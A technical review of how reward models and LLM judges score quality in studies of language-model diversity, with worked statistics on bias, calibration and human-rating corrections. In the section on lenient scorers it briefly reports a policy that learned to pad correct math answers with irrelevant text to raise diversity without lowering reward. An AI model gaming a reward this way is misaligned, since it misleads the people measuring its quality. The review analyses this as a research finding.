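Prompted language models may also favour predictable text, though not necessarily for the same reasons as people or reward models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and others, which found that LLM judges score predictable text higher than human raters do. The paper's own experiment tests whether the training that makes a language model write more predictably also makes it favour predictable writing more strongly when it acts as a judge.

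The researchers used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and saved versions from each stage of training. The seven versions wrote 1,389 very short stories for ten prompts. The researchers then calculated each story's surprise, the average negative log-probability per token, in nats. Measured with an untuned model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising than those from the untrained version. For Zephyr, the reduction was 24 to 25 per cent.

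Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers read off the probability that the judge assigned to each choice, averaged over both orders of presentation, and fitted

$$p_x=a+b\,(S_x-S_y)+c\,(\log L_x-\log L_y),$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story *x* over story *y*, *S* is surprise and *L* is length. A negative *b* means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. The table shows the results when the question was which story is better.

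| Judge | Change in choice probability per nat of extra surprise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, untrained | −5.7 points | −12 to −1 |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | −4.8 | −11 to +1 |
| OLMo-2, DPO | −6.4 | −16 to +3 |
| OLMo-2, final | −6.9 | −18 to +3 |
| Zephyr, untrained | +2.4 | −1 to +6 |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2 to +8 |
| Zephyr, DPO (final) | +7.6 | −3 to +20 |

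The two stories in a typical pair differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 nats, so the final OLMo-2 judge preferred the more predictable story by about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the untrained judge. Training raised the estimated preference by less than one point in both families. With only ten prompts, the data cannot rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

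This result concerns change during training, so it does not contradict the evidence that finished judges favor predictable text. That preference could have arisen before fine-tuning, as the OLMo-2 figures suggest. The direction of the preference is also uncertain, because each pair contained stories from two stages of training. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for training stage, the final OLMo-2 judge's slope became slightly positive. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the expected increase.

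The wording of the question had a much larger effect than predictability. When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic test of preferring a story to the same words in random order. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. Every judge passed when asked which story was better.

Typicality bias is hard to isolate, as a follow-up experiment showed. The researchers tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality by asking for improbable ones, by raising the sampling temperature and by selecting from ordinary samples. Asking did not work, and the other two methods each produced some incoherent stories. The researchers rated eight pairs themselves, each with a more and a less predictable story, without knowing which was which. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5, compared with one of the more predictable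 ones, and the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. A judge that favoured predictable stories in such a sample might do so only because they were better.

### Typicality bias in reward models

Typicality bias in annotators is a reason for concern about reward models, and it outweighs the reassurance from the small changes in LLM judges, because reward models learn directly from annotators' choices. But there is little direct evidence that reward models share this bias. Fein and colleagues correlated reward scores with the styles of particular language models, but they first subtracted each text's general predictability, so their correlations don't show whether reward models favor typical text.

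The human ratings, reward scores and predictability figures for the Infinity-Chat answers allow a rough test. If a reward model's scores rise with predictability only because predictable answers tend to be better, and the human ratings measure quality without error, the correlation between scores and predictability should be about $0.33\times0.36\approx0.12$ for a typical reward model in the study. Error in the ratings raises this benchmark, to about 0.15 if their reliability is 0.8. A correlation well above that would suggest that the reward model scores predictable answers higher than people's ratings justify. A stricter test would make the same comparison within each request.

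## Reward as the quality measure in studies of diversity

A reward model that scores familiar answers above equally good rare ones would distort results most in studies that compare a language model's quality with its diversity. These studies test whether training that improves the model's answers also makes them more alike, and many measure quality by mean reward.

### The standard design

Researchers sample several completions for each prompt, often ten or more, at a temperature of 1. They compute a diversity score for each set of completions and average the scores over the prompts. They use the mean reward as the measure of quality. They report both figures for each training method in a table, or in a plot with one on each axis and the best methods towards the upper right. Repeating the measurement at several temperatures gives each method a curve instead of a point.

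The simplest diversity measure, distinct n-grams, divides the number of different sequences of *n* words in a set of completions by the total number of sequences. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, which gives 0.67. "Time is a river" and "time flows like a river" score higher, at 0.86, although they express the same idea. Embedding measures are meant to avoid this problem. They convert each completion into a vector that represents its meaning and subtract the average similarity between vectors from 1. A third approach counts equivalence classes, which are groups of completions that a reader would regard as the same answer.

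Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, first released in 2023. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Their main quality measure was GPT-4's comparison of each summary with a reference summary, not a reward score. They checked that GPT-4's choices were a good proxy for human preferences.

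The model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) won more of these comparisons than the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but its summaries of the same post were much less diverse, as measured by distinct n-grams and by embeddings. A measure that counts logical contradictions between completions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, and neither did initial tests on general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their diversity measures suit short texts better than long ones. They repeated the summarisation experiment with another family of models, this time using a reward model to measure quality, and found similar trends.

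### How recent studies measure quality

Later researchers have tried to recover the lost diversity, and some judge success with the same reward model used to train the policy. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for unfamiliar text to the reward. A small network predicts how the model's internal state will change with the next token, and the prediction error is the bonus. The bonus shrinks as a continuation becomes familiar, and it applies only when the policy picks a token other than its most probable one.

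With this method, called CD-RLHF, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters wrote Reddit summaries that were 16.66 per cent more diverse than those of an ordinary RLHF model. That figure is an average over four measures of diversity, on which the gains ranged from 4 to 33 per cent. The table shows two of these measures alongside the reward.

| Gemma 2B, Reddit summaries | SFT | RLHF | CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
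| Distinct n-grams (higher is more diverse) | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| Similarity of embeddings (lower is more diverse) | 0.538 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Mean reward | −0.52 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

RLHF had reduced diversity as measured by both distinct n-grams and embeddings. CD-RLHF recovered about 37 per cent of the loss in distinct n-grams but only about 18 per cent of the loss in embedding diversity, so much of the gain was in wording rather than meaning.

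The reward in the last row comes from the reward model used to train both policies, so the comparison is fair only if both exploit its errors equally. The human annotators compared only diversity, on a sample of 25 prompts. The evidence is better for the versions trained on general instructions, which GPT-4 graded on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. For all four base models, CD-RLHF scored 0.10 to 0.47 points higher than ordinary RLHF on a ten-point scale. For two of them, mean reward was slightly lower with CD-RLHF, so the two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders.

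*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus based on embeddings. Its method, DQO, represents each completion as a vector of length 1 and calculates the determinant of the matrix of similarities, which equals the squared volume that the vectors span. For two completions with similarity *c*, the determinant is $1-c^2$, so it rises from 0.19 to 0.75 as *c* falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

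DQO's quality scores on writing tasks also come from the training reward. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, mean reward was 5.65 after training on reward alone and 5.92 with DQO, while a measure of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.64 to 0.69. But the paper's appendix lists a mean reward of 6.56 for what appears to be the same DQO configuration, and that 0.64-point discrepancy is more than twice the reported gain.

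Chen and colleagues also report the highest reward among ten completions, which rose from 8.39 to 8.74. This is best-of-10 selection with the reward model used to train the policy, so a wider spread in that model's errors raises the maximum just as a wider spread in quality does. Most of the gain comes from the higher mean reward. As with CD-RLHF, the human participants judged only diversity, here on 18 prompts.

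Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a training method called DARLING, which multiplies each completion's reward by a measure of how many other completions in its group a classifier considers different. The rewards come from Athene-RM-8B, but the main quality comparison instead uses GPT-4o to judge general answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge creative writing.

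They compare DARLING with GRPO and with Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), a 2025 method from Lanchantin and others. GRPO favours completions whose rewards are above their group's average. DivPO applies DPO to pairs in which the preferred completion is the most unusual of those with high rewards. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating (Elo) | Distinct answers out of 10 |
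|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

DivPO produced more diverse answers than GRPO but lower quality, whereas DARLING improved both. The judges were not used in training, so this is stronger evidence than similar training rewards would be, though the judges may still share some of the reward model's preferences. The creative-writing criteria also include originality and avoiding clichés, on which DARLING's model did particularly well, so unusual writing can itself raise the quality score.

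DARLING's diversity measure is less independent than its quality measure. Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human-labelled pairs as the classifier that counts distinct answers in the evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit errors common to both would look more diverse than it is. It is some reassurance that the share of distinct four-word sequences, which played no part in the training, rose from 92.8 per cent with GRPO to 96.0 per cent with DARLING.

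Multiplying the reward by diversity also makes the result depend on the undetermined constant in Bradley-Terry scores. If a completion scores 2, raising its diversity factor from 0.67 to 1 raises its product from 1.33 to 2. If it scores −2, the same change lowers the product from −1.33 to −2, so the method penalizes diversity instead of rewarding it. Anyone who copies the method has to make sure that the scores are positive first.

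| Study | Main quality measure | Did this measure train the policy? | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | GPT-4's comparison with a reference | No | Preferences used to check GPT-4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Mean reward, plus GPT-4 grades on MT-Bench | Yes for reward, no for GPT-4 | Diversity |
| Chen and colleagues | Mean and highest reward | Yes | Diversity |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Equivalence labels for the classifier |

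### NoveltyBench's utility score

Some researchers combine quality and diversity in a single score. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, do this for 1,100 prompts that allow many answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They sample ten completions per prompt and sort them into equivalence classes with a classifier trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Two completions belong to the same class unless a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79 per cent in the main text and 71 per cent in an appendix.

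The quality grades come from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which the team chose for its high score on RewardBench. To turn its scores into grades from 1 to 10, they scored 2,400 completions to MT-Bench questions and chose a mapping that makes the distribution of grades match that of GPT-4's. For example, if GPT-4 gave 30 per cent of the completions a 9 or more, the mapping should also give about 30 per cent a 9 or more.

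The distributions can match even if the two scorers disagree about individual completions, since even random scores could have the right proportion of each grade. The mapping applies the same cut-offs to every prompt, although the undetermined constant may differ between an MT-Bench question and a request to roll a 20-sided die. The ranking of answers to a prompt still comes entirely from the Skywork model, whose scores agreed only weakly with people's preferences on the Infinity-Chat pairs.

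The utility formula assumes that a user reads completions one at a time and asks for another with probability *p*, called patience, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. Repeated answers are worth nothing. For *k* completions,

$$U=\frac{n_1u_1+p\,n_2u_2+p^2\,n_3u_3+\dots+p^{k-1}\,n_ku_k}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{k-1}},$$

where $u_i$ is the grade of completion *i*, and $n_i$ is 1 if its class is new and 0 if the class has already appeared. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the highest possible utility at 10.

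Suppose a model gives three answers, of classes *a*, *a* and *b*, with grades of 8, 8 and 6. The second answer counts for nothing, so the utility is

$$\frac{8+0+0.64\times 6}{1+0.8+0.64}\approx 4.85.$$

If the reward model wrongly scores the unusual third answer as a 3, the utility falls to 4.07. The table compares these results with the ordinary mean grade and with two other sets of answers.

| Classes | Grades | Mean grade | Utility |
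|---|---|---|---|
| *a, a, a* | 8, 8, 8 | 8.00 | 3.28 |
| *a, a, b* | 8, 8, 6 | 7.33 | 4.85 |
| *a, a, b*, with *b* misjudged | 8, 8, 3 | 6.33 | 4.07 |
| *a, b, c* | 8, 1, 1 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

The model would get its highest mean grade by repeating itself. Utility is still higher if the model gives the third answer, even after the error, because an underrated new answer adds more than a repeat. The formula therefore reduces the effect of a bias against rare answers but does not remove it. Only new answers count after the first completion, so a more diverse model's utility depends more on how the reward model grades unusual text.

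### Does the scorer favour Gemma models?

The Skywork reward model is built on Google's Gemma 2, and Gemma 2 models had the three highest utility scores among the 20 models in NoveltyBench. Diversity does not fully explain their lead, because they scored higher than models that gave about as many distinct answers.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
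| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |

The Gemma model scores at least half a point higher in each pair, even when the other model is far larger. Gemma's answers may be better on these prompts, or the reward model may give higher scores to phrasing typical of its own starting model. Zhang and colleagues do not test for this bias, and no people graded the answers for quality. Scoring the same completions with a reward model from another family, trained on different preference data, would be an easy first check.

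A similar doubt applies to the comparison with human writers. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, often in a word or two. Asked to name a grey filly, they gave names such as "Jumpy" and "Winter", whereas GPT-4o proposed "Silver Mist" and explained what the name evokes. When the researchers showed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time, both models achieved higher utility than the human group. Their diversity was only about equal to the human group's, so the result could have depended on how the reward model scores bare answers.

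### How a false trade-off arises

Suppose a prompt has two kinds of answer that readers find equally good. The reward model gives the common kind a 2 and the rare kind a 1, perhaps because of typicality bias. A model that produces the two kinds equally often has a mean reward of 1.5. A model that produces the common kind 90 per cent of the time has a mean reward of 1.9.

| Share of common answers | Chance that two samples differ in kind | Mean reward | True quality |
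|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | Equal |
| 70% | 42% | 1.7 | Equal |
| 90% | 18% | 1.9 | Equal |

A plot of these models would show a smooth trade-off, in which the most diverse model loses 0.4 points of quality. That loss comes entirely from the reward model, which scores rare answers lower than common ones. If the study reported the mean reward for each kind of answer separately, all three models would score 2 on common answers and 1 on rare ones.

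Win rates do not solve the problem. If the 90 per cent model and the 50 per cent model each give one answer, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the first model's answer 59 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

Counting only answers above a quality threshold can make the problem worse. With a threshold of 1.5, every common answer passes and every rare one fails. All three models then appear to have just one kind of good answer, and the most diverse model appears to fail half the time. DivPO can make the same error when it selects unusual completions from the high-reward group, because a good answer that the reward model underrates may never enter that group.

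### When varied but poor text passes

A scorer can also understate the loss of quality that accompanies greater diversity. Suppose that one model always gives answers worth 8 out of 10, while another gives answers worth 8 half the time and incoherent answers worth 3 the other half. The true means are 8 and 5.5. If a lenient scorer gives the incoherent answers a 7, the measured means are 8 and 7.5, a difference of 0.5 points instead of 2.5. The second model may well score high on diversity, since incoherent answers rarely resemble one another.

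Chen and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in mathematics. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, the policy learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised its diversity without affecting its reward. To avoid this, they replaced the correctness check with a reward model. Even a biased broad quality score therefore has advantages over a narrow one.

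NoveltyBench's formula has some of the same leniency, because even the worst new answer gets a grade of 1, while a repeat counts as 0. In the earlier table, one good answer followed by two different bad ones scores 3.87, but the same good answer given three times scores only 3.28. This follows from the assumption that a user who asks again gains nothing from a repeat, but a user who sees only one randomly chosen completion would prefer the model that always gives the good answer.

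### How training can repeat the error

The reward model's error has a larger effect when it also trains the policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives the best policy:

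$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

For two completions *a* and *b* to the same prompt, the ratio of their probabilities becomes

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a)}{\pi^{*}(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

When β is 0.1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the ratio of common to rare answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A policy that started with equal shares of the two would almost never give a rare answer after training. Its mean reward would rise from 1.5 to 2, so the loss of rare answers would count as an improvement in an evaluation that used the same reward model, or another with the same bias.

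Much smaller gaps also matter. With Bradley-Terry scores, the exponential takes the odds that people prefer one answer over another and raises them to the power 1/β. In an example where β is 0.1 and the model uses two metaphors equally often before training, if 55 per cent of people prefer the first, the odds are 1.22 to 1. Their tenth power is about 7.4, so training changes the shares to 88 and 12 per cent. If two-thirds of people prefer the first, it becomes 1,024 times as likely as the second. Training would then nearly eliminate an answer that a third of people prefer, even if the reward model predicted people's preferences perfectly.

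If a reward model gives common and uncommon answers equal scores, training leaves their ratio unchanged, so a policy that starts with 90 per cent common answers continues to give 90 per cent. An unbiased reward model can therefore stop training from adding to the imbalance, but it does not correct the imbalance the policy already had.

In a simple example of narrowing, Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city to visit and then asked each one 100 times. The model trained on reward alone recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. The DQO model named 11 cities, most often Budapest, which it recommended 45 times. The experiment does not show how the reward model scored each city, so Tokyo could have dominated because of its reward, its probability before training, or both.

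A diversity bonus has to be large enough to offset the gap in reward between completions. DQO adds α times the logarithm of the determinant of a similarity matrix to the total reward of a group of completions. It first adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix to keep the logarithm finite. For two completions with similarity $c$, the determinant is then $4-c^2$, so the bonus for two unrelated completions is at most $\alpha\log(4/3)\approx0.29\,\alpha$ larger than for two identical ones. With α at 1, this difference cannot offset a reward gap of 1, although DQO shrinks the gaps by scaling its rewards down during training.

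If a bonus offset the reward model's error exactly, the policy in the example would return to equal shares of common and rare answers. Its mean reward would then drop from 2 to 1.5, and the usual table would show this correction as a half-point loss of quality.

The formula for the best policy also implies that a stronger KL penalty should preserve more of the starting policy's diversity. Sun and colleagues found that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity and lowered the reward, but Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty lowered both diversity and performance. Training runs stop short of the best policy and can reach quite different ones, so the formula describes a tendency rather than the result of any particular run.

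### Measuring quality without a reward model

Computer programs can be checked for quality in a way that doesn't depend on style. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wrote 108 programming prompts that describe a function's inputs but leave open what it should do with them. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it returns a result for every test input without an error, and two valid programs count as the same if their results match on every input.

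The researchers define effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid programs divided by the number sampled. They also use a version based on pairs of programs. For creative writing, they used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini grade each story's quality and each pair's similarity. They calculate a pair's effective diversity by multiplying the two quality grades together, then multiplying the result by one minus the similarity.

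The table compares models trained with reinforcement learning against SFT models. Each figure is the difference in means, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and is positive when the reinforcement learning models had the higher value.

| Measure | Programs | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Diversity in meaning, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | +2.76 |

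The usual finding that reinforcement learning makes answers more alike comes from ignoring quality, and it reverses when quality is taken into account. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the models trained on preferences again produced more duplicates than the SFT models did. They had seemed more diverse when quality was counted because they wrote many more programs that worked.

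An invented example shows how these results can all be true at once. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, 9 of them distinct, and a model trained with reinforcement learning writes 24 out of 32, 16 of them distinct. Effective diversity rises from 28 to 50 per cent, while the share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 90 to 67 per cent. A user who can run all 32 programs and discard the failures should choose the second model. The lower variety among its valid programs matters more to someone who wants to know whether training has narrowed the range of approaches the model uses.

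The result for programs does not depend on a learned quality score, but validity is a very low threshold, since a program that runs may still be trivial or useless. The comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning also come only from the Tülu 3 models, because the researchers avoided pairing them with models that Meta had trained by a different procedure.

The pairwise formula causes a further problem. As printed, it counts a valid and an invalid program as different. If a share *v* of the programs is valid, and a share *s* of the valid pairs differ, the score in a large sample is approximately

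$$v^2s+2v(1-v).$$

If all valid programs are identical, raising the valid share from 20 to 50 per cent still raises the score from 0.32 to 0.50. At higher valid shares, the effect can reverse. If half of the pairs of valid programs differ, raising the valid share from 60 to 95 per cent lowers the score from 0.66 to 0.55. Counting distinct valid programs avoids both results.

For creative writing, the quality measure is still a grade from a language model. Effective diversity is calculated by multiplying both stories' grades, so overrating a model's writing by 10 per cent raises its effective diversity by 21 per cent. If GPT-4.1 mini favours conventional stories, it could give a model a higher diversity score for writing them. The two columns of the table agree, which is encouraging, but the evidence from programs is stronger.

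### Conclusions that survive a change of quality measure

The finding that preference training makes answers to the same prompt more alike does not depend on the quality measure. It appears in the Reddit summaries, the programs, and DARLING's comparison, where GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. The finding does depend on the diversity measure, since in the creative writing that Shypula and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning made the wording of the stories more varied but their content more alike.

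Preference-trained models also do better than models with only supervised fine-tuning when quality is measured by GPT-4's comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini's grades or the execution of programs, though the size of the improvement may differ from that in reward-model scores.

Findings about model size are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in a family tend to give fewer distinct answers. The smallest Gemma model has the highest utility score in their results, but the smallest Llama model has the lowest in its family. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models had slightly higher effective diversity in both programs and stories. Whether a small model is the better source of varied answers therefore depends on how heavily the evaluation penalizes poor ones.

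A model does not always have to give up quality to become more diverse. DARLING improved on GRPO in both quality and diversity, according to judges that were not used to train it, and CD-RLHF's MT-Bench grades also support this conclusion. For DQO, the best evidence comes from mathematics, where the scores appear to be percentages of correct answers. Accuracy on a single attempt was almost unchanged, going from 76.8 to 76.3 per cent, while the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts rose from 87.9 to 91.2 per cent. On writing tasks, DQO's claim to preserve quality still depends on scores from the reward model used to train it.

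Estimates of how much quality is lost for a given gain in diversity are the least likely to be accurate. The loss in reward points depends on the scale of the scores and on how the reward model rates rare answers, and a bias of one point is enough to produce the entire 0.4-point loss in the example. Before treating such a loss as real, researchers need to have people compare the common and rare answers that the study's own models produced.

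## Checking and correcting reward scores

Researchers can use human ratings to correct reward scores as well as to test the reward model. If people rate a few hundred of a study's answers, researchers can estimate how far off the reward scores are for each fine-tuned model and correct its average, while still using the scores of thousands of unrated answers.

### Correcting the mean with a rated sample

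Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Suppose that *N* of a model's completions have a score *s*, and that *n* completions also have a human rating *h*. The estimated mean rating is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-s_j).$$

The first term is the ordinary mean score. The second is the correction, which is negative if the reward model is more generous than people are. The variance of the estimate is

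$$\frac{\sigma_{h-s}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N},$$

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the precision depends mainly on how closely the scores follow the ratings.

The method does not require an accurate reward model, since a poor one only widens the interval. But the rated completions have to be a random sample from the same model and the same kind of prompts as the scored ones, and the reward model must not have been fitted to these ratings. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

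In the following invented example, the researcher has already used a separate set of ratings to convert the reward scores to the human raters' scale of 1 to 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Correction (mean of rating minus score) | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Corrected mean | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Model B has the higher mean score, but model A's mean is higher after correction. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each model has 2,000 scored completions, B's raw lead of 0.4 is more than eight times its standard error, so researchers without ratings would report that lead with great confidence.

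The corrected comparison is much less certain. Suppose that people rated 200 completions from each model and that the residuals (rating minus score) have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is then $1.5/\sqrt{200}\approx0.11$ for each model's correction and about 0.15 for the difference between the models. The 95 per cent interval for A's lead of 0.2 runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so it is still unclear which model is better. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 0.2 would require about 880 ratings per model.

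The ratings show that the reward model is biased towards B, because the two corrections differ by 0.6, or four standard errors. This is enough to reject B's lead in raw score as evidence of quality, but not to show that A is better.

Rating both models' answers to the same prompts can make the comparison more precise, because the reward model's errors on a prompt are often similar for both. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.11, which would still leave A's lead just short of statistical significance.

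Each model needs its own correction. If the researcher pooled the ratings and applied the average correction of −0.8 to both models, the scores would be 5.2 and 5.6, and B would keep its full lead of 0.4. Applying the same correction to both scores never changes the difference between them. Ratings of the starting model's answers also cannot correct the trained model's scores, because fine-tuning changes both the answers and the reward model's errors in scoring them.

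### How many ratings the scores save

Using the scores can also make the estimate less precise than one based on the ratings alone. *PPI++ (2023)* notes that the original method has this limitation when the predictions are inaccurate. If scores and ratings have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of the ratings. The scores then help only if ρ is above 0.5.

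A simple remedy is to multiply every score in the formula by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the scores, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With many scored completions, the best λ reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)$ times what the ratings alone would give. The table shows how many ratings, used without scores, would match the precision of 200 ratings combined with a very large number of scores.

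| Correlation between scores and ratings | Original method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 149 | 224 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

The first row uses the average correlation for the six reward models tested on the Infinity-Chat answers. At that correlation, thousands of reward scores are worth only 24 extra human ratings, so they add little for a researcher who wants to know how people rate open-ended writing. The scores become valuable at correlations of 0.7 or more.

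### Causal Judge Evaluation

Rating a separate sample for every model is expensive, so researchers would like to calibrate a scorer once and reuse it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose doing this with a check for each new model. They first collect trusted labels for a small share of one model's answers and fit a curve that converts the scorer's scores into expected labels. The curve need not be straight, but a higher score never leads to a lower prediction. A second version combines the score with answer length before fitting the curve. They then average the converted scores and add the mean residual on the labelled answers, as in the prediction-powered estimate.

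To find out whether the calibration curve works for another model, researchers label 50 to 200 of that model's answers and test whether the mean residual is zero. If it isn't, they have to recalibrate with that model's answers or not report the model's absolute quality.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, a rerun of that model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version deliberately made unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the cheap scores and GPT-5 the trusted labels. The experiment therefore shows how well a weak language model can stand in for a strong one. If the two models share biases, this is easier than standing in for people.

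| Method | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 90.9% |
| Calibrated scores | 91.8% |
| Calibrated scores with length | 94.4% |

These are averages over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers. In the best case, with about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5 per cent of them, the method ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful model, which should be easy to rank last. Most of the improvement came from adding length. This is expected, because applying the same rising curve to every model's scores can change the models' order only if their scores are distributed differently.

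Calibration had a much larger effect on the error margins. In 50 repetitions, the 95 per cent intervals around the raw mean scores never contained GPT-5's mean. The raw scores were at a different level from GPT-5's, so a large sample only produced a narrow interval around the wrong number. After calibration, intervals that allowed for error in the fitted curve contained GPT-5's mean about 95 per cent of the time. This figure excludes the unhelpful model, for which the method is not supposed to work.

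### Where the calibration fails

The unhelpful model failed the test. Its calibrated scores were still too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It came last anyway, because its corrected mean was 0.48 and the others were around 0.75. An error of 0.31 would reverse almost any comparison between two competent models. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against using a model to judge itself without this test.

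A model can also produce scores above any in the calibration set. This is likely if the model was trained to score highly and the calibration used answers from before that training. The fitted curve is flat beyond its last point, so it converts all these scores to the same value. Landesberg and Narayan flag a model when more than 5 per cent of its scores fall outside the calibrated range. The relation between scores and labels can also drift over time, so evaluators need to collect new labels periodically.

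A model that passes may still have scores biased enough to mislead, because 50 labels give a weak test. With the residual standard deviation of 1.5 from the earlier example, 50 labels would detect a bias of 0.3 points only about 29 per cent of the time. If the reward model overrated one model by 0.3 points and underrated another by 0.3, both would often pass, and the comparison between them would be wrong by 0.6 points. A study that compares two models should therefore report the difference between their residuals, with its interval, instead of reporting that both passed.

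The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. A reward model might overrate common answers and underrate rare ones. These errors could balance for one language model but not for another that gives more rare answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing residuals within subgroups or ranges of scores. In a study of diversity, the obvious subgroups are common and rare answers.

### Correcting a win rate

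The earlier formula for a measured win rate, $\hat w=w\,s_B+(1-w)(1-s_A)$, also works in reverse. If people have judged enough pairs to estimate the reward model's accuracy when each model's answer is better, the true win rate is

$$w=\frac{\hat w-(1-s_A)}{s_A+s_B-1}.$$

In the earlier example, where B's measured win rate was 34 per cent, this gives $(0.34-0.10)/0.40=0.60$, the true win rate. But dividing by 0.40 multiplies any error in the measured rate by 2.5, and errors in the two accuracies add further error.

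Landesberg and Narayan compared this kind of win-rate correction with their own method on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The win-rate correction's denominator averaged 0.41, and its intervals were about nine times as wide as theirs, partly because counting wins discards the size of each score. But it was more accurate when they changed the share of wins in the calibration set from about 51 per cent to 30 or 70 per cent. Its average error stayed below 0.01, while their own estimate was wrong by 0.14. Researchers who cannot make the rated sample resemble the full one may prefer the win-rate correction despite its wider intervals.

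### Task checkers and human raters

Every correction brings the score closer to some trusted measure, so the meaning of the corrected score depends on that measure. Each alternative to a reward model removes some errors and introduces others.

| Measure | What it fixes | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Task checker, such as a unit test or answer key | Ignores tone, length and formatting | Covers only what someone can specify in advance |
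| Crowd raters | Measure ordinary readers' preferences directly | Miss errors that take time or knowledge to find |
| Expert raters | Can recognise subtle errors and good craft | Small samples, high cost and professional tastes |
| LLM judge | Adapts to new instructions without retraining | Its own preferences, often close to those of the models it judges |
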